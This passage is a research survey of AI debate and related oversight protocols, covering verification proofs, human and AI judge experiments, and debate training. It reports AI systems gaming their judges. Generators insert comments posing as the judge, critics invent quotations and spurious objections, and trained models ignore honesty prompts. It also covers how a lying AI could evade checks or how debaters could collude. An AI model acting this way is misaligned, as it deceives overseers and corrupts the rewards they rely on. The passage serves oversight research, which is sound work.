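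Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives its guarantee for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob can deal with obfuscated arguments because he only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on its parts. The argument about ten ranges has a sensitivity of 10, so with a limit of 4 it loses immediately. Alice has the harder job, because she must be able to answer every sub-question and find a way of splitting the claim that isn't too sensitive. As in prover-estimator debate, a true claim loses if she can't. If exactly 50 papers do support the finding, an honest Alice has to find another argument.

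The guarantee that an honest Alice always wins depends on a judge who never errs. If the judge gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied. Taking the majority of three answers to each final question lowers this chance to about 8% if the errors are independent.

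Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, the final questions are all different, and a checker must reach the right verdict with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The checker then needs at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

answers from the oracle. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 1%, that is 63 answers, so the 293 debates are within a factor of five of the minimum. The proof works by finding a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion but that the checker is unlikely to ask about. The checker would usually see the same debate whether those answers were true or false.

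This minimum covers Bob and the judge together, including Bob's predictions of what a person would say. A Bob with enough computing power could predict the answers to all 970,299 questions and show the judge a single error, as in doubly-efficient debate. The theorem therefore limits how much total work the two can save, but not how much work people can hand over to Bob. A protocol would need to use more than questions and answers to get below the minimum. The older theory of interactive proofs uses the code behind each answer, but human judgement has no readable code.

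### Proofs without a truthful AI

Debate needs one debater to argue for the truth. If both AIs prefer the same false answer, neither points out the error. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a judge could manage with a single AI that might be lying.

Without a helpful opponent, a judge can't always catch a lying AI by checking a few of the oracle's answers. If a verdict depends on every one of a million answers, the AI can change one of them, and the judge would have to check nearly all of them to notice. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the result, a lying AI then has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so random checks will probably find a false one.

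Suppose only 33 of the 99 papers really support the finding. An AI that says most of them do must misreport at least 17, and 13 random checks would miss all of those less than 9% of the time. But the condition is about the true answers, which the judge doesn't know. If 49 papers support the finding, the AI needs to misreport only one, and the checks would probably miss it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can work out the sensitivity from the answers Alice gives, whereas the judge here has to assume that the true number of supporting papers isn't close to half.

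Random checks work only if the AI has settled on all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. In one protocol from Chen and colleagues, the AI sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of answers, so it can't change them later without being caught. It then proves that these answers lead to the result it claims, and the judge checks a few at random. This is safe only if the AI can't break the cryptography. Another of their protocols avoids cryptography but makes the judge do much more work. A third needs just one question, but it handles only oracles that follow a simple algebraic formula, as a suitably encoded database does, and nobody has shown that human judgement does too.

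Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with developers' ability to reset their own models. Developers can save the state of an AI, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI doesn't remember the first question, so it can't adjust its answers to make them consistent. Its replies are then as fixed as if it had written them all down beforehand. The protection fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the developers don't reset.

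| Protocol | Condition on the problem | Questions to the oracle | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Robust | Proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, more if later questions depend on earlier answers | The judge's work grows with the length of the computation |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Robust | About $2/\varepsilon$ | The AI must be unable to break the cryptography |
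| Chen and colleagues, algebraic oracle | The oracle follows a simple formula | 1 | The AI must be unable to break the cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | Robust | About $1.8/\varepsilon$ | Developers must control everything the AI can remember |

For the two robust protocols with a stated number of questions, a false result can pass up to a third of the time when that number is used. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance.

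Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, but Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that guessed the digit from six pixels. The computation ran it on up to 67 million sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. The result could tolerate about 30% wrong answers. The verifier needed 74 to 80 questions to bring the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, while the AI's side took about 60 times as long as running it.

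The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that it is useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated this majority without a proof, by asking the classifier about a similar number of random pixel sets. They also chose pictures on which the vote was not close. If more than 1% wrong answers could change a result, the same certainty would take about 2,800 questions.

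Many verdicts that matter are not robust. If the company broke the law with a single unlicensed shipment, one page among hundreds decides the case, and random checks would probably miss it. Debate suits such cases better, because an honest opponent can point to the page. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority, but this can require more checks than putting each question to one person. Suppose a verdict depends on 100 judgements all being right, and 99 people would answer each one. Then 50 false answers out of 9,900, about 0.5%, are enough to overturn one judgement and change the verdict, so the judge needs about 400 checks. Putting each question to one person would take only 100.

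Robustness also doesn't protect an honest AI from a careless judge. Both sets of protocols reject a result as soon as one checked answer differs from the oracle's. If people gave an inconsistent answer 1% of the time, a protocol with 76 checks would reject an honest AI more than half the time. A version that tolerated a few mismatches would probably work better, but the published theorems don't cover it.

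These protocols also need a full description of the procedure that leads from the small questions to the verdict. Li and colleagues require only that everyone has agreed on a simple rule for combining the parts of a claim, and Alice can work out how to split the claim during the debate. Chen and colleagues leave open whether a single AI could prove its answer to a question that people don't know how to work out even in principle.

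## Does debate help human and AI judges reach the truth?

The proofs about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who answers small questions correctly. Experiments can test whether debate also works with the people and AI models available now. In the experiments below, the debaters were people or AI systems that had not been trained against the judge, and every question had a known answer. Debate has usually helped when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, but results have been mixed when the judge had the same information.

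### Debates about hidden evidence

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018, with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Two AIs argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, which they could choose but not fake. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

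Early debates in ordinary language were less successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, in 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people debate questions about the long stories in QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching. Neither one nor two rounds of arguments significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues classify these as experiments in which the judge could see the passage.

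In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the passage from the judge. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, had read the passage, a science-fiction story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had checked against the text. In consultancy, a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with AI debaters. For every turn, the debater wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the most persuasive.

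| Debaters or consultant | Judge | Accuracy without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 did badly in the 2023 experiment partly because it used the story poorly. It quoted less than half as much as the human experts, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also worse at deceiving judges. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for humans. Because GPT-4 lied so badly, its results make consultancy look safer than it is.

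The mistakes also differed between the two protocols. With human experts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, while the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. More skilled experts should make the debate errors rarer and the consultancy errors more common. Consistent with this, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made their AI judge more accurate and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. However, Michael (2024) points out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes every consultant scores exactly 50%, so part of consultancy's poor result comes from the judge's gullibility.

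These experiments provide some of the best evidence that debate can save human effort. In the human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, but their accuracy was within about nine percentage points of the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated for someone who had read all of it. The results also bear on faithfulness, because the answer key was close to what the judge would have concluded from the full text. The researchers had kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time agreed.

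The judges were less good at knowing when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues gave each judge a score of

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Saying "50%" at once scores −1, while a judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores below −6. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. The averages for human consultancy and both kinds of AI session were between −1.16 and −1.24, so on this measure those judges would have done better to toss a coin at the start.

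Judges' confidence can still help an overseer decide which verdicts to accept and which to investigate in another way. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts from human judges who were less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

All of this depended on quotations the debaters couldn't fake. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

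### When the judge sees the same information

Hiding the story from the judge creates a large knowledge gap between debater and judge, but the gap is unusual because the judge could answer most of the questions after an hour's reading. A person overseeing a much more capable AI might have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with AI judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

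When judges couldn't see the article, debate made all but the weakest more accurate than they were when answering alone. Giving judges the article worked better still, so debate is useful for material they can't read or don't have time to read.

The gains mostly disappeared when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when the debaters were two copies of itself. A judge that knows as much as the debaters has little to learn from them and may be misled by the wrong side, while a very weak judge may be unable to use their arguments. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, which would leave them poorly prepared to judge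 arguments.

The large gains on hidden stories therefore show that debate can bring out evidence, but they are a much weaker test of whether debate can help a judge follow reasoning beyond the judge's own ability.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between one round of debate and three. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters after each round, and accuracy stayed the same.

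### A consultant who has to lie half the time

Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, partly because of how consultancy works. Michael and colleagues made their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time to represent the worst case of approval training. A real AI model would usually be right much more often. Kenton and colleagues accept that this setup probably makes consultancy easy to beat.

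They therefore also looked at cases in which the AI picked its own answer. It picked correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, where it faced no opponent, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where a second AI argued against its choice, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more of its right ones.

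On the questions with hidden articles, open consultancy gave the higher overall accuracy. Someone who just wants an answer may do well to trust an AI that is right 88% of the time. But if the verdicts are used as training rewards, trusting the AI has the same weakness as OpenTrust, because the AI is also rewarded for the 12% of its answers that are wrong.

### People who already have an opinion

People already have views on many important questions, and those views may be wrong, whereas readers of an obscure science-fiction story start with no view of the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after a session of about 11 minutes with GPT-4o,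 which could cite reference sources.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). People with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and could be due to chance.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a similar test on less familiar subjects, such as quantum computers and printed human organs. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people's average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

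The improvement with debate is statistically clear, but accuracy after debate was still low, at 57.6%. People started below 50% because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit a mistaken belief that about half the participants held. Only 92 people took part in this debate experiment, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing or than the 48.8% after consultancy.

The table shows who changed their minds. It covers everyone in the two single-judge experiments by Carro and colleagues, but only the people with mainstream views in the COVID-19 experiment.

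| | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| New technologies, debate | 11% | 35% |
| New technologies, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate corrected mistaken people no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage came from misleading far fewer of the people who were already right, which is evidence of robustness against an AI that argues for something false. The pattern did not hold for the COVID-19 sceptics, who changed their minds similarly under both protocols.

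The choice of baseline matters here too. In the COVID-19 experiment, people finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant had argued for it, and 37% of the time when the consultant had argued against it. If a consultant were right with probability $p$, and people responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would be

$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p)$$

This exceeds debate's 70% once $p$ is above about 0.7. A consultant that chose its own answers could easily be that accurate on these claims. People would then be right more often than after a debate, but they would still be easy to mislead whenever the consultant was wrong.

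Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects a person's wider misunderstanding or only the claim in dispute. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might read a debate about American policy on them, then answer a question about an accident involving one. Accuracy on such related questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the earlier questions, but the difference could be due to chance. A clear gain would have suggested that people understood the subject better, which a faithful method should help them do.

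### Juries and votes

A single judge may misread a debate that most people would judge correctly. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had separately read the same debate, and combined each group's answers to see how much voting would help.

| Way of combining three answers | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
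| Vote weighted by each person's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Most of this gain comes from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the answers, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading a debate. If three people are each right 59% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the researchers found. Weighting by confidence added about three points, which could easily be chance with 72 groups.

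Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another experiment, two to four people who had read the same debate discussed it for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes could be due to chance. Voting seems a better use of people's time because they don't have to meet.

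The researchers also tested panels of AI judges, telling some members of each panel to start from a mistaken belief. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a lone copy with the right answer switched to the other two copies' answer 26% of the time, while a lone copy with the wrong answer switched 18% of the time.

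Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the argument that a jury needs members with different weaknesses. But members of the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, such as age and education, so the experiment can't show which difference helped.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as single judges, without giving them a mistaken belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. Most of the other models showed no clear change. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debate.

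Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of when debate helps an AI judge. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In debate, a critic (the same model in another role) could agree or disagree with the proposer, while in consultancy the proposer argued alone. The proposer was never assigned a wrong answer to defend, which makes this consultancy a fairer baseline than one where the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

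The main measure was macro-F1, their replacement for plain accuracy. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", it uses

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

For the verdict "incorrect", a hit is a faulty solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a sound solution that it rejects, and a miss is a faulty solution that it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are sound. A judge who accepts them all is 74% accurate, but has an $F_1$ of 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge who accepts 67 of the sound solutions and rejects 16 of the faulty ones is 83% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.77.

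The table gives the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, instead of summarising what the other models had said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Critic better than the judge alone? | Judge checked for itself, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
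| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | Yes | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | Yes | 88% to 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | Yes | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | No | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | Barely | 67% to 53% |

From these results, Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. For example, if the critic gives an input that it claims makes a program fail, the judge should work out what the program does with that input. In the two pairings without a gain, the critics' verdicts were hardly more accurate than the judges' own, and the judges checked less once a critic had given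 its view.

For debate to help, the critic has to be better at checking answers than the judge, and developers can measure this before they rely on debate. It isn't enough that models find checking an answer easier than producing one, since that was true in all five pairings, including the two in which debate had no effect.

These conditions are a plausible hypothesis, not an established rule, because only five pairings were tested. In each pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the results can't show whether one would be enough alone. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. The result for the larger Qwen pairing depended on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain was 7.3 points, because the judge did better in consultancy.

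In the successful pairings, the critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. With the critic's help, the judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own. The judge had already received almost all the information the critic had, and later speeches from the same models added little. For a single verdict, developers could therefore have the critic speak once and skip the rest of the debate. Later replies might still matter when developers use debate for training.

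Debate helped mostly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject many more correct ones.

However, if the judge is almost exactly as accurate as the critic, developers could get similar results by using the critic's verdicts directly. The judge is needed when the critic may be dishonest, and this experiment didn't test that, because the critic could give its own verdict. The critic's mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions. A dishonest critic might invent convincing objections to correct solutions, and a judge that only summarised those objections would be easy to fool.

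### What short questions leave out

All these experiments used short exchanges that the judge could read in full. None tested the kind of debate the efficiency proofs rely on, which follows one line of a huge argument down to a point the judge can settle. They also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a puzzle or a question about a short story rarely requires an argument too large to search for a flaw.

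Using questions with known answers also simplifies the judge's task. In the human experiments by Michael and colleagues, the debaters later rated about 13% of the official answers as arguable or wrong. In those cases, judges had to work out what the question writer had in mind. If people asked their own questions, the right answer could depend on why they were asking and what they valued. The debaters would first have to find that out, and Michael and colleagues warn that a debater might persuade the person to interpret the question in a way that favors the debater's side. An answer key written in advance can't reveal this kind of unfaithfulness.

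Experiments with fixed debaters test robustness less than the other properties. Half of the debaters argued for false answers, but only because they were told to, and often not very well. Most of the AI debaters had training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse at lying. Michael and colleagues also accept that their human debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Finding them would probably take debaters that practise against the same judge thousands of times and keep the strategies that win.

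## Does debate hold up when models are trained to win it?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI, so experiments with debaters that aren't trained on the judge's verdicts leave out the main part of the proposal. Training is also the harder test, because each win makes a model more likely to argue the same way again. If the judge tends to believe whichever side writes more, the model will probably learn to write more.

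The proofs about debate show that if the judge answers small questions correctly, honesty wins at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy. They don't show that training will reach equilibrium, and if the judge makes mistakes, the winning strategy may be to cause them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models how debaters learn. They face a series of questions and have to work out the judge's standards from the verdicts, without seeing the right answers. In some specially constructed cases, debaters that oppose each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters that cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

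Each wrong verdict can also cause many mistakes in this model. For any whole number $d$ above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $dk$. With $d = 20$, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 2,000 wrong answers, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers but some are corrupted, the number of mistakes need not be much larger than the number of corrupted answers when that number is large. These worst cases were built for a proof and don't predict how often a language model would go wrong.

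### Early attempts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain from training debaters, after an attempt by Radhakrishnan in 2023 found none. They used questions about stories the judge could not see and assigned an answer to each of two copies of Llama 3 8B. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers continued the debate from each, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

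The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. A consultant trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story, while the consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations. The debaters' win rates followed almost the same pattern with a different judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to the judge they trained with.

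Refutation seems to have contributed little, because the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. The researchers assigned the sides, so training could teach the model how to argue for an answer but not which answer to give.

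Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, and the models hardly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, even though it trained on a stronger model's verdicts as ground truth. The prover barely changed during training. In one debate, it split a claim into parts that had little to do with the claim, and the estimator gave every part a probability of about 50%.

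Guan and Hou conclude that even when incentives favour honesty at equilibrium, models may not be able to learn from them in training. Li and colleagues argue that training is much more stable with a protocol like theirs, in which the best strategy doesn't depend on the opponent's. But Guan and Hou used models with only 1 to 8 billion parameters and shallow debates. Their prover learned almost nothing, so their results can't show whether a better learner would discover honest arguments or tricks.

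### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

The strongest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acts as both generator and critic. The generator solves a competition maths problem, and the critic argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The judge stays fixed during training.

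The generator's reward is the share $r$ of the votes it receives, and the critic's is $1 - r$. If the generator receives six of eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The rewards add up to 1, so one role's reward can rise only if the other's falls.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The generator started slightly below that and soon overtook it. For comparison, they also trained one generator without a critic and another that was rewarded for matching the correct answers.

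A critic can hack the judge too, by getting it to reject correct solutions. The researchers therefore needed a measure that falls in both cases, and chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Of all solutions, $p$ is the share that are correct and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The researchers counted a falling MCC as hacking. The table shows example MCC values for a set of 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions.

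| Invented example | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable judge | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 |
| Judge fooled by the generator | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.29 |
| Judge fooled by the critic | 35 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.41 |

In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

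$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The 45% figure is rough because the researchers trained with true answers only once, and a slightly different peak in that run would change the percentage noticeably. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Why staying at the peak matters

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, much as in Wang's experiment with smaller models. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there for many more training steps.

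This matters more than the two extra percentage points. The researchers could see when each run peaked because they had the answers. A developer who trains a model to write research plans has no answer key and sees only the reward, which keeps rising after the peak. The 74.7% and 72.6% figures were both taken at the peak of each run, so they understate the advantage to a developer who can't tell when the peak occurs.

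In the transcripts, the generator trained without a critic inserted comments into its solutions that posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A generator trained with a critic did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

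Such tricks transfer easily from one problem to another. A comment that impresses the judge may work on any problem, whereas a method for solving one kind of equation helps only with similar equations. The researchers suggest this explains why rewards on training problems and new problems were closer together when they came from an AI judge than when they were based on true answers. They also suggest that even a few tasks on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour widely.

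A simpler remedy was to show the judge two solutions and reward the one it preferred. This led to hacking sooner, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness.

Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. One prompt told the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacks earned rewards. In another test, the generator was told to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the prompt and reached a similar peak to before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so readily.

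### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the generator hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the hacking, and letting the generator reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and a critic alone. Preliminary tests with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a reply.

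These results suggest that replies can matter in training even if they add little to a single verdict, a possibility that Elasky and colleagues had left open in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

The debates were often poor. When arguing to the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied with counter-accusations in bold type and capitals. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the reply, and the generator's first answers improved.

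The researchers care about those first answers because developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training and discard the critic and any replies. They explain this in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer who makes the strongest possible case, whatever the truth. They accept a critic that lies if it leads to better answers. A lying critic would be much less acceptable in a debate that someone reads to make a decision, as the participants in the COVID-19 experiment did.

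However, the critic has to oppose the generator. If both roles already preferred a wrong answer, they could cooperate to fool the judge, so the researchers intend this training for models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

Debate helped only when the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without this restriction, critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic began to win on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that a generator that loses whatever it writes can't learn which of its solutions are better.

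The main experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, but didn't limit the critic's private reasoning. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training probably produces judge hacking by default. The critic has an advantage partly because it speaks second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

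Under this limit, a hundred words may be too few to explain why a proof fails in a case its author never considered, though they are enough to point out a wrong sign in an equation.

Another experiment suggests that critics have trouble convincing a judge even when they can tell whether a solution is correct. The researchers kept the generator's solutions fixed and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and convincing a person of it. The slow improvement could be because the judge changes its verdict too rarely, or because its votes are too erratic for the critic to learn from.

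The judge's task was also harder than in the theory of debate, where the judge needs to settle only the disputed step. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposed a mistake, the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself.

Training with a critic also takes more compute. The researchers gave about half of each batch to the critic and cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. They have not yet shown that the benefits carry over to tasks without a checkable answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

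### Two experiments with different results

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used reinforcement learning to train a generator and a critic on maths problems with a weaker judge. Their generator became more accurate too, but their critic learned to make spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training.

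Answers can improve while the judge gets worse because this kind of training depends on how solutions to the same problem score relative to each other. Suppose the judge gives correct solutions an average score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, and the critic's bluster then lowers these averages to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher than wrong ones on average, so the generator continues to learn. If all the scores fall to zero, the generator can no longer learn, because no solution scores higher than another.

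The Google DeepMind researchers think the difference comes from the starting point. Wells and colleagues used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of them, and their judge could already assess most solutions. They limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and may gain more by inventing some. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

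Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked in 2026 whether the critic needs training at all. They simulated training by selection and left the models' weights unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker judge then scored the results. To imitate a better generator, the researchers picked solutions that scored well. To imitate a better critic, they picked critiques that did the most damage. With as much selection as possible on both sides, the chosen solution $a$ is the one that achieves

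$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's score for solution $a$ after critique $c$.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but adding a critic reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where extra reasoning by the solver helped more than debate did.

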